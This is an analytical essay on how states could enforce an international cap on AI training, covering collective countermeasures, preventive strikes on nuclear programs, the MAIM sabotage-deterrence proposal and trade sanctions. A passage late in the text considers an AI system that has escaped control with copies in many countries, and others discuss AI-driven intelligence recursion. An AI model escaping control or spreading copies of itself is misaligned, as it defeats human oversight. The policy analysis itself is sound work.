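*Collective Countermeasures in Response to Cyber Operations under International Law* (Martynova, 2024) describes bolder texts that the Commission had considered. Its early drafts distinguished international crimes from lesser wrongs, which might have allowed every state to respond to a crime. James Crawford, the lawyer in charge of the final drafts, later proposed letting any party to a shared obligation take countermeasures at an injured party's request, and letting any state act against a serious breach of an obligation to the whole international community. Cuba and India feared that powerful states would abuse such rights, and some critics thought they would intrude on the work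 of the UN Security Council. The Commission also found state practice too sparse to show that a right already existed, so it left the matter to the future development of the law.

### Obligations to everyone

The International Court of Justice described obligations owed to everyone in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, and lost because only Canada could bring that claim. But the Court remarked that all states have a legal interest in seeing some obligations met, such as those prohibiting aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

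In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no harm, unlike Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees. In July 2022 the Court rejected this objection and held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another for breaking it. Of the Convention's roughly 150 parties, The Gambia, a small country on another continent, was the one that volunteered to sue, with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

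The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change dealt with a danger more like those an AI treaty would address. The Court found that every state owes the community of states a customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to the climate, and that parties to the climate treaties owe their treaty obligations to all other parties. Uninjured states may therefore demand that a violator stop, but the opinion did not settle whether they may take countermeasures.

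To sue over a treaty violation, a state needs both standing and a court with jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue because the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes between its parties. Without a similar clause, an AI treaty might give every party a legal interest in compliance with the cap but no court that could hear the case.

### Whether a limit on AI would qualify

Under a treaty that capped AI training to protect all its parties, each party would probably owe compliance to all the others, especially if the text were explicit about this. The treaty would not bind a state that never joined. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the If Anyone Builds It version of the MIRI team's draft treaty, would have parties assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against AI development in such states. But the parties' agreement would not cancel their existing obligations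 to an outsider, so any measure that broke those obligations would need another legal basis.

Customary law might supply one, because it binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, points to states' duties to take due care and to prevent cross-border harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, goes further and argues that states already have an obligation to regulate AI. The climate opinion gives such arguments some support, because it treated the duty to prevent cross-border harm as owed to everyone.

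The analogy is far from secure. The Court could rely on decades of scientific assessments and on climate treaties that nearly every state has joined, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A duty of due care also requires reasonable precautions but sets no computing limit, so a government could train a very large model, publish its safety tests and maintain that it had been careful. Other states would struggle to show a breach clear enough to justify freezing its assets. An agreed limit would give them a much stronger legal basis for enforcement than existing customary law. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the industry's own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

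### What uninjured states have done

States have taken measures on behalf of others for decades. The International Law Commission listed several cases, including these:

| Year | States that acted | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | United States | Uganda | Trade embargo over genocide |
| 1981 | United States and other Western states | Poland and the Soviet Union | Immediate suspension of airline landing rights |
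| 1982 | European Community, Australia, New Zealand and Canada | Argentina | Trade sanctions, at Britain's request, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands |
| 1986 | United States | South Africa | Suspension of landing rights over apartheid |
| 1998 | European Community | Yugoslavia | Flight ban and freezing of funds over Kosovo |

Uninjured states were unsure of their legal ground when they punished violators. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice to end it, and the British government at first intended to give that notice but then banned the flights immediately. It said that President Slobodan Milošević's human rights record had forfeited Yugoslavia's right to notice "on moral and political grounds". When the Netherlands suspended aid to Suriname in 1982, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, rather than claiming a right to take countermeasures.

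Martin Dawidowicz surveyed more cases in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017), including sanctions on Myanmar, Libya, Syria and Russia, and concluded that the law now permits such measures. Some of the cases come from outside the West, such as the Arab League's 2011 decision to freeze Syrian government assets.

Skeptics accept that the sanctions happened but question whether they establish a customary rule. Such a rule requires both a general practice and a belief among states that the law permits or requires it. Governments that impose sanctions seldom call them countermeasures, and many sanctions may have been retorsion. Dias (2024) argues in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that a state with no legal interest in the broken obligation may not take countermeasures, though it may help the injured state take its own. Where the obligation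 protects a collective interest, Dias finds insufficient evidence that uninjured states have a right to take countermeasures, but growing support for one since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The largest test so far came after that invasion, when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves. In December 2023 the United States proposed that the G7 countries confiscate them, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024). The legal scholars Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston argue that Russia broke obligations owed to all states, so even uninjured states may take countermeasures to make it pay reparations.

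A freeze is fairly easy to defend legally because governments can lift it. Confiscation is harder to defend, since money Ukraine has spent cannot go back to Russia, and Russia would lose one of its reasons to comply. Supporters of confiscation can reply that countermeasures need be reversible only "as far as possible" and that the money could count toward what Russia owes. Governments have mostly avoided the question. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loan from the profits on the frozen assets, leaving the assets untouched.

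### What governments say the law is

The clearest official statements concern cyberattacks. In 2007 cyberattacks overwhelmed government, bank and media websites in Estonia. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured by a cyberattack may take countermeasures to support the victim. A few months later the French defense ministry rejected the idea, concluding that collective countermeasures "are not authorised" (quoted in Schmitt and Watts 2021).

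In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue examined 33 national statements on cyberspace and found 11 that addressed countermeasures by uninjured states. Governments justify these countermeasures by arguing either that the violator broke an obligation owed to everyone or that the victim asked for help, and they often confuse the two arguments.

| Position | States, with the year of the statement |
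|---|---|
| Permitted if the obligation was owed to everyone | Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) |
| Permitted collectively, in a statement that does not specify the obligation | Estonia (2021) |
| Permitted on both grounds | Ireland and Costa Rica (both 2023) |
| Open to the idea | New Zealand (2020), Denmark (2023) |
| Not permitted under current law | France (2019), Canada (2022) |
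| Unclear | United Kingdom (2022) |

The trend favors Estonia's position, but the sample is small and mostly Western. It includes no states from Africa or Asia, and it leaves out both the United States and China, whose consent an AI treaty would need most. Martynova notes that China has even said that the law of state responsibility has not yet gained international consensus.

Supporters of Estonia's position argue that it is unfair to leave a weak victim to face a powerful attacker alone. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) observe that France and Canada, which object to it, are technologically advanced. Their objections may be sincere, but believing that the law forbids retaliation on behalf of others also gives a capable state a reason to refuse a weaker state's request for it.

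### The fear of abuse

Crawford acknowledged that collective countermeasures bring to mind "power politics and gunboat diplomacy". Every state would formally hold the right, but it would be useful mainly to those with large markets, big banks or advanced technology. Such a state could invoke the common interest to pressure a rival, while other states would not dare use the same right against it. In Verdier's terms, this would give the world's police legal authority without making them police themselves.

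The 2017 blockade of Qatar suggests how states could misuse countermeasures. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut their land, sea and air links with Qatar and described this as countermeasures against its alleged support for terrorism. Some of them claimed to be direct victims, while Delerue suggests that the others' measures could count as a response to a breach of obligations owed to a group of states. In an AI dispute, a government might similarly accuse a competitor of secret training and restrict its chip supply for commercial reasons. Brazil has also warned of the danger of punishing the innocent in cyberspace, where an attacker can pose as someone else.

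Crawford proposed two safeguards, a request from the victim and a limit to serious breaches. Requiring a request shows whether the supposed victim wants help, but it works badly for a training cap because a breach may threaten everyone without injuring any particular state. Limiting the right to serious breaches would suit a cap better, provided that someone other than the enforcer decides what is serious.

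A draft from 2000 would also have required states acting together to coordinate so that they stayed within the legal limits. Without coordination, ten states could each impose a proportionate penalty and together do far more harm than the breach justified. The requirement might also expose free riders, since governments that meet to divide up the measures will notice who has offered nothing.

### A right that obliges nobody

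In Thompson's model of sanctions, a clear right to respond would mainly reduce *p*, the political loss that an enforcer suffers when others oppose it. The enforcer lost 10 by ignoring the violation and 13 by punishing it against opposition, and 7 of that 13 was political. If a recognized right reduced the 7 to 3, the enforcer would lose only 9 by punishing, so it would punish even without support. A right would also make it safer for the third state to back the sanctions, because fewer people could call them unlawful.

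The ten-state example is less encouraging. Suppose that legal and diplomatic risk accounts for 4 of the 28 points that states lose by stopping the violator, and that a clear right to act removes this risk. Two states acting alone would still be worse off, since each would lose 12 points and gain 10. It would still take three states acting together to come out ahead, and the other seven would still do better by staying out.

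Extending a right to more states could even make a response less likely. Suppose only one injured state may respond, at a cost of 2.5 for a benefit of 10. It will respond because it knows nobody else can. If ten states with the same cost and benefit have the right, the volunteer's dilemma model predicts a 21 percent chance that none of them uses it. This drawback matters less if the injured state was too weak to respond alone, as Estonia feared it might be.

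A clear legal right to punish a violator does remove one excuse for abstaining. Turkey can say that it follows only sanctions approved by the United Nations, and an abstainer in an AI dispute could say that the law did not allow it to freeze anyone's assets. If a treaty plainly allowed asset freezes, other parties could press the abstainer harder on whether it opposed the punishment or only wanted to avoid the burden of taking part.

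Article 41 of the Commission's articles is the closest that general international law comes to requiring states to act. It directs states to cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the ban on genocide. A cap on AI training would not be a peremptory norm. Even for genocide, the article does not specify how much any state must contribute.

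Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, the two governments should find a cap easier to accept. But a state that sincerely prefers mutual restraint can still want other states to bear the burden of defending it.

Rules on standing can at least help with litigation. *The design of enforcement* argues that an international body should have the power to bring cases when the benefits of a rule are widely spread. An AI treaty could give its secretariat this power, so that a case would not depend on a state volunteering to bring it. But the secretariat would have no AI chips to withhold and would still need states to carry out most penalties.

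### Writing the rules into the treaty

Under Article 55 of the Commission's rules, a special rule in a treaty displaces the general one, so the parties to an AI treaty could resolve most of these uncertainties among themselves.

They could begin with the definition of a breach. In general, a state may not take countermeasures until a breach has occurred, and a training run might cross the cap only in its last weeks. If the treaty also prohibited undeclared chip clusters and refusals to admit inspectors, the other parties could respond months earlier. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), the second of the two *Just Security* articles by Martin and Kelly, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. Defining breaches by what inspectors can count or visit would leave less room for dispute than imposing a general duty to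 develop AI safely.

The treaty could also let parties rely on the inspectorate's findings, so that an enforcer acting on an official finding would owe the target nothing if the finding later proved wrong. A shared fund could compensate the target instead. Without this protection, a state that is 80 percent sure of a violation, and would owe 15 points if mistaken, faces an expected liability of 3 points. That is more than its equal share of the burden of stopping the violator, which is 2.8 points.

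The treaty could declare that a breach injures every party, which would give each of them standing to respond. It could then list the permitted responses, such as stopping chip sales, freezing assets and suspending cloud services, and provide that these do not violate any trade, aviation or investment agreement between the parties. Because the parties would have consented in advance, these responses would no longer be countermeasures and would not have to end as soon as the violator complied. The parties could, for example, agree to sell the violator no advanced chips for two years after it deleted the illegal model. Penalties that outlast the breach would restore some of the deterrence lost under general international law.

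Badly written treaty procedures could leave enforcers worse off than they would be under general international law. WTO members need authorization before they retaliate, and Canada and Mexico received it in 2015, about seven years after they first complained about American food labels. If an AI treaty required similar authorization and barred other responses in the meantime, a violator could finish its training run long before any state could lawfully respond. Drafters could avoid this by letting states take temporary measures as soon as inspectors report a breach and having a tribunal review those measures afterwards.

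## Preventive strikes by one state

An embargo can fail because one supplier keeps selling to the violator, but an air raid that destroys the violator's data center works even if no other state takes part. One capable government could therefore enforce a training cap alone, though other states might not welcome the raid.

### Why one state is enough

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced best-shot goods in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), with the example of several batteries firing at a single missile heading for a city. If one battery hits the missile, the city is safe even if the others miss. Destroying a weapons program is much the same, because a second raid adds nothing once one has succeeded.

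In the ten-state example, stopping the violator cost 28, which was too much for any state to bear alone. A state that could stop it with a strike costing 8 would gain 2 even if nobody helped. Several such states might each wait for another to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but governments usually know which of them has the most to fear. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when they felt highly threatened by that country, for example because the two had fought before.

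### Why it may act too soon or too hard

The economist Martin Weitzman described an opposite of free riding, which he called the free-driver problem, in a 2015 article on solar geoengineering. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight may be so cheap that one country could do it for the whole world. The country that wanted the most cooling would then set the temperature for everybody, including countries that the cooling harmed.

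A preventive strike raises the same problem if it also harms other states. Suppose one state gains 40 from stopping the violator and the other nine gain 10 each, or 130 in all. The first state loses 8 by striking, whether or not the suspected violation is real, so it will strike once it is 20 percent sure of the violation (8 divided by 40). The level of certainty the ten states together should require depends on how much the strike harms the other nine, for instance through retaliation or higher oil prices.

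| Harm to each of the other nine states | Total cost to the ten | How sure the ten should want to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6% |
| 2 | 26 | 20% |
| 4 | 44 | 34% |
| 8 | 80 | 62% |
| 12 | 116 | 89% |

If the strike harms nobody else, the most threatened state waits longer than the group would like, because it ignores what the others would gain. If each of the others loses more than 2 from the strike, that state acts too soon. The calculation leaves out the harm to the target, and counting it would make the group even more cautious.

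The same state may also use too much force. Suppose it is certain of the violation and can choose between covert sabotage and bombing. Sabotage works 70 percent of the time, and the state loses 2 by carrying it out. Bombing always works, but the state loses 8 and each of the others loses 5. After subtracting these losses, the state gains 26 on average from sabotage and 32 from bombing, so it bombs. The group as a whole would gain 89 on average from sabotage but only 77 from bombing.

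### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, had bombed the site the previous September but done little damage. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq did not retaliate. Iraq abandoned the reactor and secretly began trying to enrich uranium instead. By one widely cited account, the nuclear program's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when the United States and its allies attacked it in 1991, and UN inspectors dismantled the program after the war.

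In 2007 Israel learned that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined because American intelligence agencies could not confirm that the reactor was part of a weapons program. Israel destroyed it alone that September. The United States had the stronger air force, but Israel had more to fear and accepted weaker evidence. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another reactor. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the Islamic State later seized territory around the site, so many critics of the raid came to be glad of it.

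The Iranian case is much larger, and it isn't over. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, although it had no bombs that could reliably reach the deepest enrichment plant, at Fordow. The United States did, and it joined nine days later. Israel was the most threatened state and the United States the most capable, and Israel seems to have drawn the United States in. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and the attacks on Iran killed more than 1,000 by the Iranian government's count. Iran also fired on an American base in Qatar, which had taken no part in the attacks.

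The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked early assessment by US military intelligence put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. A second war began on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign, and also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A joint US-Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. Countries that had no say in the decision have since paid for it through higher oil prices.

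Nobody outside Iran can now measure what remains of the program. When the first strikes began, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency can no longer establish how much of that uranium is left, what form it is in or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, and in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*,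 2026). Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

### Whether strikes delay a program or spur it on

Supporters of strikes can point out that none of these three countries is known to have built a bomb. The raid on Osirak deprived Iraq of its most immediate source of plutonium, Syria is not known to have tried again, and Iran lost machinery that took decades to build. Even a short delay can matter if something else stops the program in the meantime, as the 1991 war did in Iraq.

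Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making bombs and that French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed an attempt. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm commitment, and that the raid turned this into a determined secret program. Before 2025, Iran had the means to make a bomb, but American intelligence agencies judged that it had not decided to make one. Its leaders now have more reason to want one, and fewer inspectors are watching.

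Both readings can be true, because a strike can destroy a country's equipment while strengthening its motive. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the equipment is to replace and whether the attacker can see the country starting again. Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor, whereas Iran has its own engineers and may still have the uranium.

Delaying a loss is also worth much less than preventing it. Suppose a state values next year's points at 90 percent of this year's, and a strike only postpones a loss of 40 points by two years. The postponement is worth 7.6 points (40 minus 81 percent of 40), slightly less than the 8 points the attacker loses by striking. For a state with 10 points at stake, it is worth 1.9. To justify the strike, the delay has to last longer or the attacker has to use it to obtain something permanent, such as an inspection agreement. The strikes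 on Iran have so far made inspections harder to get.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A treaty violation does not create another exception, and countermeasures may not involve force.

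Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state may use force only after it is attacked. Many others accept force against an imminent attack, and usually cite Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state in the early 1840s. After British troops destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, Webster wrote that a state must show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preventive strike on a program that is years from producing a weapon fails this test. Some governments and lawyers therefore read imminence more broadly, and ask whether the state would get another chance to defend itself.

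Israel made roughly this argument in 1981, saying that Iraq's reactor would soon contain radioactive fuel and that bombing it after that would endanger Baghdad. In Resolution 487, all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq received no compensation. The United States held back a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months. The ban on preventive force thus had its own second-order free-riding problem, because punishing the raid would have required members to give something up, while condemning it did not.

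Objections have weakened since then. Almost no government protested the 2007 strike, partly because Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. The Security Council did not condemn the June 2025 strikes, and the United States could have vetoed a condemnation. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, written by critics of American policy, argues that the 2026 war was unlawful and is part of an escalating pattern of the United States treating the prohibition on force as optional. If violations keep going unpunished, states could eventually change their view of what the law is, though many governments still reject preventive force.

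Weitzman proposed to remedy free driving by having countries decide by supermajority vote, so that the most eager one could not act alone. The Security Council already has a stricter version of this rule, because authorizing force requires nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A UN panel recommended in 2004 that states worried about a distant threat take their evidence to the Council. Going to the Council would not help if the United States or China broke an AI treaty, since either could veto action against itself.

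Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so on the usual readings of Article 51 no state could lawfully bomb a data center to stop it. A government might argue that the training run was its last chance to act, but this closely resembles the argument that the Council rejected in 1981. The argument does have some merit, because a finished model is far harder to contain than an unfinished one. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, that training ordinarily leaves many copies on different chips, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The MIRI team's draft treaty provides for "protective actions" against forbidden AI development, but lawyers dispute whether a state's advance consent to force would still be valid if the state objected at the time of the attack.

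An AI system that had escaped everyone's control would raise a different legal problem, because the state where its servers stood might have done nothing wrong. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 essay from Future of Citizenship, examines how international law applies to using force against rogue AI. If the host state consented, another state could help it destroy the servers. If it refused, the attacker would probably rely on the contested doctrine that a state may act against a non-state group when the host government is unwilling or unable to. The United States used this doctrine to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria. Applying it to software would stretch it considerably, and a system with copies in 20 countries would require a separate decision for each country.

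### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on preventive sabotage. Under this system, a state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

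The argument has three main premises. First, a state that alone controlled superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals or even make their nuclear weapons useless, so rivals could not safely trust its promises. Second, that state might lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Third, rivals can stop such a state because today's leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point to data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and a fragile chip supply chain. Protecting all this would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive.

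The most likely trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make this less dangerous, such as agreeing on which projects are acceptable, letting inspectors verify them, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

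MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, and it largely avoids second-order free riding. Covert sabotage costs far less than an embargo, and the saboteur benefits whether or not anyone helps. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat works even if the target never learns who carried out the sabotage. In Thompson's terms, a state that stays anonymous avoids *p*, the political loss from opposition abroad. But it also gives up the reputation for toughness it might have gained.

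### Objections to MAIM

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that states cannot see one another's AI progress well and that sudden advances could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, also feared attacks based on bad intelligence. The danger grows with the number of states able to attack. If five states could each disable a data center, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a rival's AI progress warranted an attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 41 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this general problem the unilateralist's curse, because the party that most overestimates the case for acting decides for everyone.

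Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections and talks. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. The threat is unlikely to deter a state from a recursion that it thinks its rivals won't notice. An outsider may see a data center but be unable to tell whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside it.

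David Abecassis of the MIRI team objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage. They also argue that MAIM doesn't need a precise red line. They point out that the United States has never said exactly which attacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But capable states may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, so this is weak evidence that an ambiguous threat deters.

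Attacks on data centers would also work less well as computing spread out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better algorithms, better chips and training methods that link distant sites will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. A strike would then have no single target, and deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this and want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a verification-based regime.

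Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Sabotage by rivals would leave the state little worse off than stopping voluntarily, because it would lose its program either way. Countermeasures that have to end as soon as the violator complies have the same weakness. The violator loses so little by getting caught that it will comply only if it is almost certain that others will stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even against a state that keeps trying, because it slows the project, forces the state to spend money on protection and steers it toward safer methods. On this view, MAIM would work mainly by physically preventing superintelligence, and would have to keep doing so.

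Repeated sabotage could become more dangerous each time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers to improve their security, possibly with AI systems that find and fix software flaws, and note that few cyberattacks have done severe damage even in wartime. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden model might then fire on the suspected site and start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage states from heavily fortifying their projects, and would treat doing so anyway as a sign of hostile intentions. But a government might fortify a data center only because its rivals had announced plans to sabotage it.

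Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright. An unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which looked more successful then than they do now. Five months later the United States was at war with Iran again. The attacks also left the IAEA unable to track Iran's uranium, and MAIM depends on states being able to monitor one another. A state whose data centers had been sabotaged could similarly expel inspectors and rebuild in secret.

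### Violators with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States struck them. Governments have been much more careful with countries that had them or could do comparable damage. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. The United States planned a strike on a North Korean reactor in 1994 but decided to negotiate instead, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Nobody has bombed North Korea's program since it tested a weapon in 2006. The states most likely to exceed a cap on AI training, the United States and China, are both nuclear powers.

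The danger of nuclear retaliation makes strikes less likely but also widens the gap between the attacker's own risk and the risk it imposes on others. Suppose a strike carries a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war in which each of the ten states would lose 1,000. This adds 10 to each state's expected loss from a strike. A state with 10 at stake would now never strike, since it would expect to lose 18 by doing so. The state with 40 at stake would still strike if it were 45 percent sure of the violation. The ten states together would expect to lose 108, so they should want to be 83 percent sure.

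Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a nuclear power would take the risk anyway, because waiting could seem more dangerous than acting if it believed that a rival's superintelligence would soon make its nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They say that other states could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and they expect international norms to change accordingly. Such fears would make a state's threat credible only to the extent that its rival knew about them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the main governments would already have to believe in MAIM for it to work.

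Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, but thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. However, a government that restrains its own laboratories gives up money and perhaps a lead over its rivals, while attacking a nuclear power would put its cities in danger. Even a government that feared superintelligence might therefore restrain its own laboratories and hope that another state would attack the violator.

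## Making punishment cheap or profitable for the enforcer

A government that leaves punishment to another state is usually trying to avoid a loss, and a treaty can reduce that loss. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this is hard because only a harsh penalty deters a serious violation, and harsher penalties usually do more harm to the states that impose them. Treaty drafters have tried several ways to make penalties harsh without also harming the enforcers.

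### Trade bans that protect the enforcer's industry

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals, bans members from trading them with non-members and from importing certain products that contain them, such as refrigerators.

Barrett argues that this ban was credible mainly because of leakage, the tendency of production to move to countries that have not restricted it. A country that phased out CFCs stood to lose business to countries outside the treaty, and banning their goods protected that business. Although leakage discourages a country from acting alone, it gives treaty members a selfish reason to punish.

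Suppose each of the ten states loses 2.8 points by closing its market to a violator but keeps 3 points of business that would otherwise have moved to the violator. Each gains 0.2 points by closing its market, whatever the other nine do, so none has a reason to abstain.

The ban also affects countries deciding whether to join. A country that stays out loses little while the treaty has few members, but a great deal once most of its trading partners belong. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause.

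Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol. It is hard to tell how much the trade ban contributed, because rich members also paid poor ones to comply, and chemical companies developed substitutes.

Barrett writes that when Russia threatened not to comply with the treaty in the 1990s, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, and that this worked although their threat was more implicit than explicit. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, gives a more complicated account. In May 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the January 1, 1996, deadline for ending production and use of certain chemicals. It had met its earlier targets only because its economy had collapsed. It asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports.

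When the members met in Vienna that December, developing countries that competed with Russia to sell the same chemicals pushed for a wider export ban than the treaty's compliance committee had proposed. They expected to profit from the punishment. The members adopted a compromise over Russia's objection, without the vote Russia had demanded. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* let Russia sell to industrialized former Soviet republics such as Belarus and Ukraine, provided that they did not resell the chemicals. It did not explicitly ban sales to anyone else, and Werksman doubted that the members had imposed a ban at all.

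Werksman expected the money to matter more. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid Russia in installments and attached conditions to each. The first grant was $8.6 million. Russia still broke the rules in 1996, and the members expected it to do so again in 1997, according to a later decision published by the Ozone Secretariat. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, donors eventually agreed to compensate Russian producers for closing their plants, which had half the world's capacity to make CFCs and related chemicals. The threat may have kept Russia negotiating, but the other members paid for much of its compliance.

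An AI treaty could use leakage too. A model trained above the cap might attract customers from companies that had obeyed it, so a government with its own AI industry would have a commercial reason to keep the illegal model out of its market. A government without one would have no industry to protect, and its businesses would probably want the better model. Chipmakers, by contrast, lose sales by punishing. A state that wanted the model for its army or intelligence services would not need foreign customers.

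If enforcers profit from punishment, they are also more likely to abuse it, as critics of collective countermeasures fear. Russia's competitors could point to a real violation, but other enforcers might not have one.

### Clubs that withhold benefits from outsiders

Climate policy lacks an easy target like the trade in CFCs, because almost all goods take energy to make. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries each keep a minimum price on carbon emissions, for example $25 a ton, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Non-members would still benefit from the better climate, but they would pay more to sell to the club.

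Nordhaus calls this an external penalty because it comes from a separate relationship, trade. Members of a climate club keep cutting emissions while they punish, unlike the punishers in Barrett's repeated game.

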